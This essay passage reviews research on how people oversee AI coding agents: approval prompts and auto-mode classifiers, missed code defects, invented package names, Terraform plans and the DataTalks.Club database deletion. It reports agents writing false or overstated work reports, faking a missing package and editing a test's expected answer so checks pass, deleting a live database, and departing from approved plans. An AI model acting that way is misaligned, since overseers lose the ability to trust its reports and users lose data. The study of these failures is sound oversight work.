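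Three-quarters of the developers take extra care over deletions, yet Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. The two groups are different people, and checking more carefully than usual may still not be careful, but the findings are difficult to reconcile. One interviewee complained that reading everything defeats the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Another said there was no way to go through all the requests.

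A survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, led from North Carolina State University and published in November 2026, compared how carefully developers review code with how carefully they approve agents' actions. Among careful code reviewers, 61% (64 of 105) often approved some kind of action without looking closely, not much lower than the 67% among the rest (65 of 97). The groups are too small to rule out that careful reviewers are moderately better at approvals.

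The survey covered seven kinds of action. The share of developers who often approved an action without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services. So developers take the stakes into account to some degree. But those working on safety-critical systems, where a failure could injure someone, reported approving actions without close review more than other developers did for six of the seven kinds.

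Among developers who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more prompts, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and the gap remained. These developers may rely on something other than the prompt. In the whole sample, 57% said they watch the agent's output and step in when needed. That works when an agent goes wrong slowly, but much less well when a command empties a folder in under a second.

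The 61% includes every developer who often approves at least one of the seven kinds of action without a close look. This can be reasonable when the action is familiar and harmless, so Wu and colleagues call it a habit, not a mistake. Their respondents are not a representative sample of developers. They recruited through social media and a paid survey platform, and discarded 380 of 583 submissions, many because someone had finished implausibly fast.

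### Automatic approval becomes the default

On August 14, 2026, a week after publishing the experiment, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. It later extended this default to every plan for sessions in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

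In Claude Code's auto mode, a command that the classifier accepts runs without prompting the user. If the classifier blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Users can also write rules that force a prompt for certain commands.

Whether this adds or removes protection depends on what the user was doing before. Auto mode sets aside the broadest allow-rules, such as the one for all Python programs, so the classifier now checks commands that those rules would have let through. Developers who actually read every command lose that human check, and in March Anthropic called the switch "arguably a regression" for them. Its August announcement still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

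Reserving attention for a few serious cases seems wiser than spreading it over hundreds of prompts, and some Anthropic customers do this. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three companies, describes an engineer at the software firm Gusto who leaves auto mode when working on live infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. A manager at the health-technology firm Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

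People do not necessarily read prompts well even when the prompts are few and important. In another of Yan's groups, a model handled eight harmless actions and left ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. These 44 people blocked 53.9% of the seven, no better than the group that had to approve everything. A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" in 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went beyond the task. Participants had explicitly approved 90% of the unrequested actions that took effect in this group.

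Willison (2026), in the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to click OK every few steps, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Anthropic claims that auto mode resists attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. Outside firms had tested this for Anthropic, with good results, but Willison wants more independent confirmation. He would prefer to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm.

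Anthropic offers a version of this in its sandbox, which restricts the agent to set parts of the computer and network. Anthropic found that the sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. In the formula, a sandbox raises *t*, the rate of bad commands that people can tolerate, because a bad command can do less damage inside it. It has little effect on the catch rate. The sandbox has to be set up correctly, and its restrictions have to be loosened for tasks that need more of the network or machine.

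## Generated code with faults that the tests miss

A dangerous command usually does its damage as soon as it runs, but a fault in program code can do no harm for months, until the program receives an input that it handles wrongly. Programmers look for such faults with tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. A passing test is good evidence that the code handles those inputs correctly, but much weaker evidence about other inputs. Coding agents often revise their code until the tests pass, so any remaining faults are ones those tests can't detect.

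### An experiment with planted faults

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people catch silent defects of this kind. The 36 participants, mostly intermediate programmers by their own estimate, each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent.

In each task, the participant asked the agent to write one function, a small part of a program that does a single job. The agent put its code straight into the file. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own inputs or question the agent about it. Before handing in the code, they had to get it through hidden automatic checks. They were warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

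The researchers decided beforehand what code the agent would deliver. Each participant got correct code in two tasks, code with a silent defect in two, and, in two others, code that visibly failed the checks and had a comment pointing out the problem. Participants could hardly overlook the visible failures, since they couldn't finish until the code passed.

The programmers resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had resolved the defect, so it was nearly useless for telling whether a defect remained.

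If people can accept one seriously faulty program in 10,000 taking effect, the system can produce up to about one in 6,100 when a check with this catch rate is in place. That is a little more than the one in 10,000 it could produce with no check.

### A billing function that ignores refunds

One of the functions had to work out the total for each member of a club from a list of charges. An approved charge adds to the total, a cancelled charge counts for nothing, and a refund reduces the total. The agent's code treated refunds like cancellations and ignored them. With some made-up amounts, the effect looks like this:

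| Entries for one member | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| $50 approved | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $20 cancelled | $50 | $50 |
| $50 approved, $50 refunded | $0 | $50 |

A programmer who tries the second row seems careful, because it tests one of the task's special rules, but the faulty code handles that row correctly. The only test entries that expose the defect are those with a refund. The programmer could also have found the defect by reading the code, because its treatment of refunds plainly differs from the task description.

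Nine of the twelve participants who received this defect resolved it, the best result for any task. The worst result was for a function that merges overlapping classes in the same room. The agent had written `<=` instead of `<`, so the function also merged back-to-back classes, and one participant in twelve caught the error. The other four tasks had catch rates between 25% and 50%.

The overall figure of 39% therefore depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted, and each task's figure comes from only eleven or twelve people. The tasks were also short exercises with nothing at stake, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because of that. Programmers may be more careful with their own projects, but those projects are also much longer and harder to read.

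### Where the checking stopped

The participants were not simply lazy. In 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory checks. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got, and the 43 failures break down as follows:

| How far the participant got | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
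| Tested a plausible risk that wasn't the actual defect | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In about two-thirds of the failures, the participant never examined anything specific to the task. One of these participants ran the tests and the compulsory checks and said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". In interviews before the experiment, another coding-agent user said they did not go through the agent's work "unless it is not working".

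These people relied on a passing test, or a program that ran, instead of reading the code. This is attractive because it takes seconds and gives a clear answer, but rerunning the supplied example only confirms the first result. Asking the agent to check its own code isn't much better if the user doesn't know what it tested, and the agent may well repeat the misunderstanding that caused the fault.

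The habit is also common outside the experiment. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which scientists described one task they had done with AI and how they judged the result. The most common check was running the code, mentioned in 52.8% of accounts. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, and 2% mentioned a review by another person, though some scientists probably did more than they wrote down. Running the code is a particularly weak check in science because the programmer often doesn't know what the right answer should look like. Much as in the experiment, the scientists' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported.

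Participants in the experiment spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Finding and repairing a defect takes time, so this difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have helped those who missed it. Skill seems to matter. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

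### What a visible failure changes

Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came right after a task with a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when a task with correct code came in between. A failure seems to make people suspicious until a single success reassures them.

That result would be important if it held up, but the evidence is thin. The 11 cases come from six people, and the difference only just passes the usual threshold for statistical significance. Participants also did about equally well on silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round of tasks and those that came after it (39% and 40%). That comparison is imperfect too, because everyone did two rounds in the same order, so half of the "before" cases followed a visible failure in the first round.

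Feedback may have had a larger effect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed. The catch rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Practice could explain part of the improvement, as could the suspicion, which one participant voiced, that "there might be a trap in the questions". Developers at work rarely learn so quickly what they missed, and they have less reason to expect a trap.

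### A human partner and an AI partner

This experiment used only AI-generated code, so it can't show whether people would have read a colleague's code more critically. Welter, Schneider and colleagues made that comparison at Saarland University in Germany (*From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, 2025). Nineteen students had 45 minutes to add features to a small password manager. Twelve worked in six pairs, and the other seven worked alone with GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code as the programmer types.

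The researchers recorded what the students said and picked out episodes in which someone tried to fill a gap in their knowledge. An episode could end in "assimilation", where the student understood the answer, or in "trust", where the student accepted it without fully understanding it. In the second case, a student might typically say, "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." The share of episodes that ended in trust was more than twice as large with Copilot as with a human partner.

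Sven Apel, the professor who led the work, put this down to "a certain degree of complacency" in Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025). The form of the help may also have contributed, as the weak version of the claim about format predicts. A human partner mostly offers talk, which somebody still has to turn into code, while Copilot offers the code itself. The study changed the adviser and the format together, so it can't separate their effects.

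It changed other things as well. The version of Copilot that the students used had no convenient way to answer questions, and a student working alone has nobody to object to a hasty decision. One person classified the episodes, although four others checked a sample. The researchers didn't measure whether trust endings let more faults through. Most of the students working with Copilot forgot that changes to the database had to be saved explicitly, but its suggestions reminded many of them, which prevented some faults.

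### How much generated code goes unread

The most widely quoted figures on unread code come from companies that sell products for dealing with it. Sonar, a code review company, surveyed developers and found that 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, according to ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*. Fewer than half said they review it before committing it, which means adding it to the project's recorded history. The article's headline gives a different figure, that nearly half don't check it. Thirty-eight percent said AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's.

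In a survey by Cloudsmith, which sells software package storage and distribution, 67% said they actively review code before deployment. The two figures could both be right, since a developer may commit code unread and review it before it goes live. *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study that raises similar concerns about verification, but teams that ship generated code may have read it carefully first.

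Sonar profits when companies worry about unreviewed code, so its figure deserves some suspicion. But it roughly agrees with the university-led survey by Wu and colleagues, in which about half of the developers said they carefully read most or all of their agent's code. A large share of generated code therefore probably goes into projects without a careful reading, though the exact percentage is uncertain. All of these figures are self-reported, and the confident participants' failure to notice silent defects suggests that people are not good judges of their own checking.

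### Reading the report instead of the code

When a coding agent finishes a job, it normally writes a short report of what it did. Many developers rely on that report to decide whether to accept the work, and some read little else. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 such reports with records of what the agents had done. In 162 of them (37%), they found at least one claim that was false or unsupported by the records.

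One agent ran a program that looks for errors in code, kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean." The remaining line showed only that the program had run, and a later check found a formatting error. Another agent combined two sets of changes, and the result passed 225 tests. The agent then sent it to the wrong place and reported "Done", so the user didn't have what the report promised.

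The researchers sorted 339 claims by type, all from cases where a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem. About 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and 13% misdescribed an observation, such as a count or test result. The sample leans towards problems that users noticed, so it may underrepresent subtler ones.

Someone who accepted the work because of the report would have been misled about something in 37% of these cases. That figure doesn't measure how often the code was faulty, since some of the claims were trivial and an accurate report can describe code with a silent defect. An unsupported claim also need not be an attempt to deceive. The sessions came from developers who had chosen to log their work publicly, so they may not be typical.

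An agent's report complicates the contrast between explanations and runnable artifacts. The report is an explanation, but it comes with finished code that the user can accept without using the report. So an explanation encourages inspection only when the person has to act on it.

Software can check agents' reports fairly well. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when it was simply asked to look for unfaithful claims. The detector only checks whether a report matches the records, so it doesn't establish whether the code is right.

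Tests can similarly mislead if the agent can change what they measure. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on setting up software projects that needed a package (a ready-made component) they had no legitimate way to get. The right response was to report that the setup was impossible. In one set of 16 runs with no rule against fabricating the package, the agent wrote its own stand-in every time, and the tests passed. When a rule explicitly prohibited this, the agent still did it in 15 of 24 runs. In a separate trial, an agent invented a missing secret key and then edited the test's expected answer to match.

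The systems running the agents mostly recorded these runs as successes. The problem looks fixable, since a simpler agent did not cheat in any of 16 runs when it had both a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem. The experiments were small and most used a single model, but they show that a program can pass all its tests even when its essential component is fake.

### Package names that a model invented

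Some faults would not show up even in a careful reading of the code. Python and JavaScript programs depend heavily on packages from the public registries PyPI and npm, where anyone can upload a package. The command `pip install` followed by a name downloads and installs the Python package with that name. Language models sometimes write this command with a plausible but made-up name.

If no package has that name, the installation fails with an error message and does no harm. But an attacker can ask the same models for code, collect the names they invent, and upload malicious packages under those names, which is called *slopsquatting*. A user who then follows the model's suggestion installs the attacker's program, perhaps without seeing any error. The line of code is identical in both cases, so the reader can't tell whether it is harmless, and it can become dangerous after someone has reviewed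 it.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of invented package names. They had sixteen models produce 576,000 code samples in response to questions from Stack Overflow and questions that a model wrote from the descriptions of popular packages. They collected package names from the install commands in the samples and asked each model which packages its code needed. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a January 2024 list of every package in the registry.

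On average, 5.2% of the packages that the commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for the open-source models. The researchers also reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name appeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none of them for 39%. The repeated names matter most because an attacker needs to predict what a model will suggest to someone else.

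Newer models still invent package names. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented, about the same as for the commercial models of 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of those could reach users of several companies' products.

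Much higher rates still occur among small models that people can run on their own computers. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small.

Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names that Churilov found, and at least one of those packages contained malware. A list of the names that all five models invented was accidentally public during those six months, but this had no detectable effect on registrations. If the registered names come up as often as the others, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a package registered only after a model had invented its name. Nobody knows how many of those packages are harmful. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware.

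Those five models answered from memory. Churilov didn't test agents that look up each package before using it, which could do much better. But confirming that a name exists is not enough, because an attacker can register a package under that name. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) found that half of the wrong names from small local models already belonged to low-quality or lookalike packages on PyPI. A useful check also has to cover the package's age, publisher and number of users. Software can do this for every install command, while a person reading the code would have to look up each name separately.

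## Plans shown for approval before they are carried out

A reader has to work out what a command or program will do. A plan is meant to list the effects in advance, so it should be one of the easiest formats to inspect. Claude Code's users reject plans more often than permission prompts (39% against 3%, according to Anthropic), though they can reject a plan without reading it closely. A plan protects people only if somebody reads it and the agent then follows it.

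### How Terraform presents a plan

HashiCorp's program Terraform sets up servers, databases and other equipment that people rent from providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The user writes a configuration describing what should exist, and Terraform keeps a record, called a state file, of what it already manages. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the program updates this record from the real equipment, compares it with the configuration, and proposes the changes that would make the two match. Ordinary software calculates the plan, even when an AI agent wrote the configuration.

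In a plan, `+` marks something that Terraform will create, `-` something it will destroy, `~` something it will change, and `-/+` something it will destroy and replace. Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent for a larger web server, storage for pictures and an encrypted database. The (invented) plan might look like this:

```
  # aws_instance.web will be updated in-place
  ~ resource "aws_instance" "web" {
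      ~ instance_type = "t3.small" -> "t3.medium"
    }

  # aws_s3_bucket.pictures will be created
  + resource "aws_s3_bucket" "pictures" {
      + bucket = "shop-pictures"
    }

  # aws_db_instance.orders must be replaced
-/+ resource "aws_db_instance" "orders" {
      ~ storage_encrypted = false -> true # forces replacement
        # (48 unchanged attributes hidden)
    }

Plan: 2 to add, 1 to change, 1 to destroy.
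```

The encryption line is the dangerous one. Terraform can't encrypt an existing database of this type, so it would delete the orders database and create an empty one. The symbol, the words "must be replaced" and the "1 to destroy" at the bottom indicate the deletion. But the line also looks like a security improvement that the owner asked for, and the plan contains no warning that the orders would be lost.

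When the user runs `terraform apply`, Terraform normally shows a new plan and waits for approval. For `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything in the state file, the prompt includes the warning "There is no undo", according to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* describes two ways to skip the prompt. The user can add the `-auto-approve` option, which works even for deletions, or save a plan to a file and apply it later.

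### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

In February 2026, an AI agent used Terraform to delete the live database of DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses on data and machine learning. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, teaches Terraform. He described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* and added details in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

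Grigorev was using Claude Code to move another website to AWS. The agent advised him to give the site its own Terraform project, but he added it to the course platform's project to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He then let the agent run `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` in a mode that skips permission prompts.

The plan would create about a hundred resources, when he had expected five or six. By the time he noticed, the agent was already applying the plan, and he stopped it partway through. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing platform and had started to build a second one.

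Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those. He says in the interview that he also told it to leave production alone and show him the list first. The agent reported that it had identified the duplicates and was deleting them, which "sounded correct" to him. Neither account describes him reading a list.

Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer and pointed the agent to it so the agent could compare the duplicates with the originals. The agent unpacked the file into the working folder, where it replaced the current one without Grigorev noticing. Terraform's record now described the real course platform.

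The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that because Terraform had created the resources, removing them with Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this made sense and let it go ahead. At about 11 p.m. on February 26, the command deleted the servers, the network and the database, which held two and a half years of students' work.

In his timeline, Grigorev calls this an "auto-approve" command, so Terraform would not have waited for a "yes". He had approved the agent's one-sentence argument for the command, not a list of what it would delete. He later wrote that he had "removed the last safety layer" by delegating `plan`, `apply` and `destroy`.

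Reading the list would probably have saved the database, though the mistake might not have been obvious. Terraform takes the names in a plan from the configuration, so the real database and a duplicate would have had the same name. The best clue would have been the length of the list, since the agent had already deleted some of the duplicates.

Fortune (2026) called a setup mistake on the new laptop the root cause, but that mistake alone only made Terraform create too many resources. The deletion became possible when the missing state file became available again.

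The incident gives some support to the weak version of the claim about format. Grigorev stopped the first bad command because the plan showed a number he didn't expect, and because creating a hundred resources takes long enough to interrupt. He had only a plausible explanation by which to judge the second command.

The automatic backups had disappeared with the database. Grigorev upgraded his AWS support contract, which added about 10% to his bill, and got a reply in 40 minutes. AWS staff found a copy he couldn't see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He couldn't have counted on this, since AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* says only that recovery "might be possible" for up to six days.

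Grigorev doesn't blame Claude. He now reads every Terraform plan and runs the commands himself, and he has turned on deletion protection. He also keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and a nightly job restores a copy of the database to check that it works.

### How developers review an agent's plan

A coding agent's plan for a new feature is much looser than a Terraform plan. In it, a language model describes, mostly in prose, which files the agent intends to change and how. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) studied how developers review such plans and whether a better format helps.

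They first interviewed ten software practitioners. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or letting them through, and five had accepted plans that they didn't fully understand. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". Quick approval was not always careless, as another practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but then read the resulting code line by line.

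The researchers then built Waypoint, a tool that turns the plan into a structured document. It marks the agent's assumptions and the evidence for each, shows important decisions with the alternatives the agent rejected, and lists checks the finished code must pass. Technical detail stays hidden until the reader opens it. Developers can comment on any passage, reject an assumption or edit the text.

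Sixteen developers each planned two features for an open-source bookmark manager that none of them knew: a trash folder for deleted bookmarks and a way for users to arrange bookmarks by hand. Each developer used Waypoint for one feature and the built-in plan mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex for the other, and the order varied. They revised each plan until they were willing to let the agent carry it out alone. The researchers later had agents implement all 32 plans without human help.

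| | Built-in plan mode | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise, including the agent's revisions | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Developers' separate requests, questions and comments | 54 | 83 |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Corrections to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Sense of control, out of 5 | 3.25 | 4.13 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan, out of 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |
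| Developers' commitments that the code kept | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

With Waypoint, developers spent more effort on what the software should do and how to test it, and less on making the plan readable. This suggests that format may improve inspection, but seven of the 32 sessions contained no request, question or comment.

It's less clear that the developers understood the plans better. Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do, but their scores on a three-question quiz did not differ significantly. A quiz that short could easily have missed a moderate improvement. The developers also rated Waypoint's plans as more complete, but not as significantly more correct.

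*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found a similar pattern with an agent that operates a computer. People missed small but important errors in a long display of the agent's steps. A new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, much as Waypoint does. It helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A format that makes people more confident without helping them catch more errors could lead them to approve more bad plans.

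Felder and colleagues didn't plant faults in the plans, so their study gives no catch rate.

### Approving a plan and checking that it was followed

The last row of the table shows whether the agents followed the plans after approval. The researchers took 51 requests that developers had added during review and that the accepted plans included, then looked for each one in the finished code and the record of the agent's work. The agents had followed 42 of the requests and broken nine.

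Tests of the required features would have missed all nine, because all 32 implementations passed, as did 16 others that agents produced without a plan. In one case, the agent built only the server side of the feature, not the web and mobile parts in the plan. In another, the developer had asked for one shared piece of code so that the agent wouldn't have to change 83 places separately. The agent created the shared code but used it in only one place and made separate changes in 34 files. In a third, the developer had asked the agent to compare the final result with every requirement, and the agent never did.

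Agents kept 31 of 33 commitments with Waypoint and 11 of 18 in the built-in mode, but better review may not explain the difference. Waypoint's instructions also told the implementing agent to run each check in the plan and record the evidence. Six of the seven commitments that agents broke in the built-in mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps, the kind of commitment those instructions enforce. The counts are also small, and the people who built Waypoint judged which commitments the agents had kept.

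Developers often approve an agent's plan without later comparing it with what the agent did. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that several developers treated a plan as an accurate account of the agent's work and checked it instead of the code. One practitioner in the Waypoint interviews barely reviewed the finished code because they had already seen it in the plan.

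Suppose that half of an agent's harmful changes are visible in its plans, and the other half occur when it departs from a harmless plan. A reviewer who judges every plan correctly but never looks at the result has a catch rate of only 50%. By the formula used earlier, the agent could produce harmful changes only twice as often as an unchecked agent for the same number to get through.

A language model can compare an agent's plan with its actions. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) includes instructions for an AI grader that breaks a plan into steps and looks for evidence of each one in the record of the agent's actions. The grader must not assume that the agent completed a step just because the task succeeded. It also ignores whether the plan was good, since an agent can follow a bad plan faithfully or carry out only part of a good one.

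Following a plan more closely doesn't always lead to better results. *From Plan to Action* (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which a coding agent worked on software problems under different plans. The standard plan helped the agent solve more problems, and periodic reminders kept it closer to the plan. But the agent did worse with a poor plan than with no plan.

Terraform performs only the changes in a saved plan, so nobody has to compare its actions with the plan. A reviewer who has understood the listed changes knows what Terraform will attempt. A coding agent is not bound to its prose plan in the same way, so a careful reading of that plan is much less useful, even though the two kinds of plan look alike to the person approving them.

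### Laboratory experiments designed by GPT-5

Plans can also take effect outside a computer. In February, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reported that the company's GPT-5 model had designed experiments for robots at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to lower the cost of making a test protein without living cells, and the best recipe cut that cost by 40%. Each design specified the mixtures for one plate, a tray that holds hundreds of tiny reactions.

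In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that human work on the experiments was largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. The main check on each design was a program with fixed rules. It checked, for example, whether the ingredients were available, the amounts were within set limits, and the plate included the required comparison samples. Some designs failed, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as needed.

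The team then chose among the designs that passed. In the first three rounds, another language model, acting as a senior scientist, criticised and scored them. The next two rounds used no scoring. In the last round, the team used scores for GPT-5's reasoning, based on criteria that human experts had written. The critic's scores were not obviously useful, since top recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs.

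Ginkgo's staff wrote the instructions that move the robots, and GPT-5 could only fill in the experimental design. Its output could be run, but only within limits that people had already set.

Over six rounds, the robots ran 480 plates that GPT-5 had designed. The paper gives a total of 29,527 different mixtures for these plates, but its figures for each round add up to 28,008. OpenAI's larger totals of 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures presumably include other plates from the project.

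The team found fundamental flaws in two of the 480 designs, but only after the robots had run them. In one, GPT-5 had changed an amount that was supposed to stay fixed, which pushed the total above the permitted volume. The team added a rule against this. In the other, a unit conversion error left out nearly all the ingredients, and the plate produced no protein. A biologist would probably have noticed that error at a glance, so human review might still have helped.

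The share of flawed designs could be higher, because a less serious mistake would look like an ordinary disappointing result. But a bad plate mostly wastes materials and time, and the measurements afterwards show which mixtures worked. One serious flaw in 240 is acceptable under those conditions, but it would be alarming for prescriptions, even if a program had checked them in the same way.

The rules tested whether the robots could carry out a design, not whether the experiment was a good idea or its product could be dangerous. OpenAI writes that it assesses biological risks separately. The 40% saving is also weak evidence about GPT-5's designs on their own, because before the fourth round the team improved the biological materials and gave the model internet access and the previous record-holders' paper. Michael Jewett, who held that record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his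 own, according to R&D World.

### What makes a plan easy to judge

A plan is easier to judge than the steps behind it when it lists effects that readers can compare with what they expect. Grigorev could see at once that a hundred new resources were too many, but he would have had to work that out if the agent had shown him the hundreds of settings behind them. A fixed structure also helps, because software can then check the parts that people find tedious, as it did with GPT-5's plates.

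Plans are much harder to judge when they depend on facts they don't mention. Practitioners in the Waypoint interviews often checked only whether the agent had understood their request, because they couldn't tell whether the proposal would work. One described a plan that relied on a connection between two systems. The network didn't allow it, but that information was deep in another team's documentation. Waypoint prompts the agent to list what it couldn't inspect, which should help with gaps the agent knows about.

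A Terraform plan has a similar weakness because it depends on the state file. When that file is missing or empty, the summary correctly shows "0 to destroy", even if Terraform is about to build a second copy of everything. The number is reassuring, and a reviewer can't tell from it that anything is wrong with the file.

The summary also leaves out consequences. In the online shop's plan, Terraform hides 48 settings because they aren't changing. One of them would be `delete_automated_backups`, which is on by default, according to GitLab's *Turn off delete_automated_backups on RDS instances*. With that setting on, replacing the orders database would also delete its automatic backups. The shop's owner could read the whole plan, understand that Terraform will delete the database, and still approve it, thinking last night's backup will restore the orders. Grigorev believed the same about the course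 database until he looked for its backups.

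## Court orders and patient messages signed unread

Court orders and doctors' messages to patients are also runnable artifacts. But more people usually read them afterwards than read a command, and some of those readers have a strong reason to look for mistakes.

### A divorce order that cited invented cases

*Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a decision of the Court of Appeals of Georgia, arose from a divorce. The couple separated in July 2021 and the wife moved to Texas. The husband filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified her by publication, normally a newspaper notice. The trial court granted the divorce that July. In October 2023 the wife asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that the husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her. After a hearing, the court refused.

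The order refusing the request relied on two cases that don't exist. The husband's lawyer appears to have drafted it. American trial judges often have one side write a proposed order, which the judge can then change or simply sign. Several people could have looked the two cases up:

| Step | Who could have checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Husband's response to the request | His lawyer | It cited seven cases, none of which seems to exist |
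| Hearing | The wife's side, the judge | The court sided with the husband |
| Draft order | The husband's lawyer | Two of the seven cases went into it |
| Signature | The judge and court staff | The order took effect |
| Application to appeal | The wife's side | It pointed out that the two cases were fictitious |
| Husband's appeal brief | His lawyer, who had now been warned | It ignored the point and added more bogus citations |
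| Appeal | Three appeal judges | They set the order aside |

The trial judge may have read every word of the order and still missed the invented citations. An invented citation has names, a volume, a page and a year, just like a real one, so the reader has to look it up elsewhere to detect it, as with the package names that language models make up. Checking two citations takes a few minutes, but a judge who trusts the lawyer has little reason to do it.

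The fault came to light because the wife stood to gain from finding it. In July 2024 the Court of Appeals of Georgia agreed to hear the case, in *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024). The husband's lawyer then filed a brief citing 15 cases, of which seven didn't exist and four were real but irrelevant to the point. The brief used one of the invented cases to support a request for legal fees. In June 2025 the court ordered a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the most it could impose. It didn't determine who or what had put the fake cases into the order, though it thought the filings looked like the work of generative AI.

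The wife could easily have lost. The appeal court had no transcript of the hearing, and without one, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law and don't review the judge's findings of fact. Watkins held that the two fake cases rebutted this presumption. If nobody had looked them up, the appeal judges would probably have deferred to the trial judge, who had apparently accepted the work of a lawyer who may have relied on a chatbot.

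The order stood for at least eleven months, but the court could still undo it, whereas Grigorev couldn't reverse `terraform destroy` on his own. In the earlier formula, a good chance of correction raises *t*, the rate of harmful output that people can accept, but raises it much less for somebody who can't afford an appeal.

One response is to make the person who submits a document vouch for it. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Emadi, 2026) extended such a rule to proposed orders as well as briefs in one judge's division of a Georgia trial court, for both lawyers and people representing themselves. A certificate makes it easier to punish someone who didn't check, but people can also sign the certificate without checking.

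### Two federal rulings that skipped review

The judge in the Georgia case relied on a lawyer's draft, but two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, issued rulings in 2025 that their own staff had prepared with AI. Both judges withdrew and replaced their rulings. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for an explanation, and the judges replied in letters dated October 20 and 21, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges Admit to AI Use After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025).

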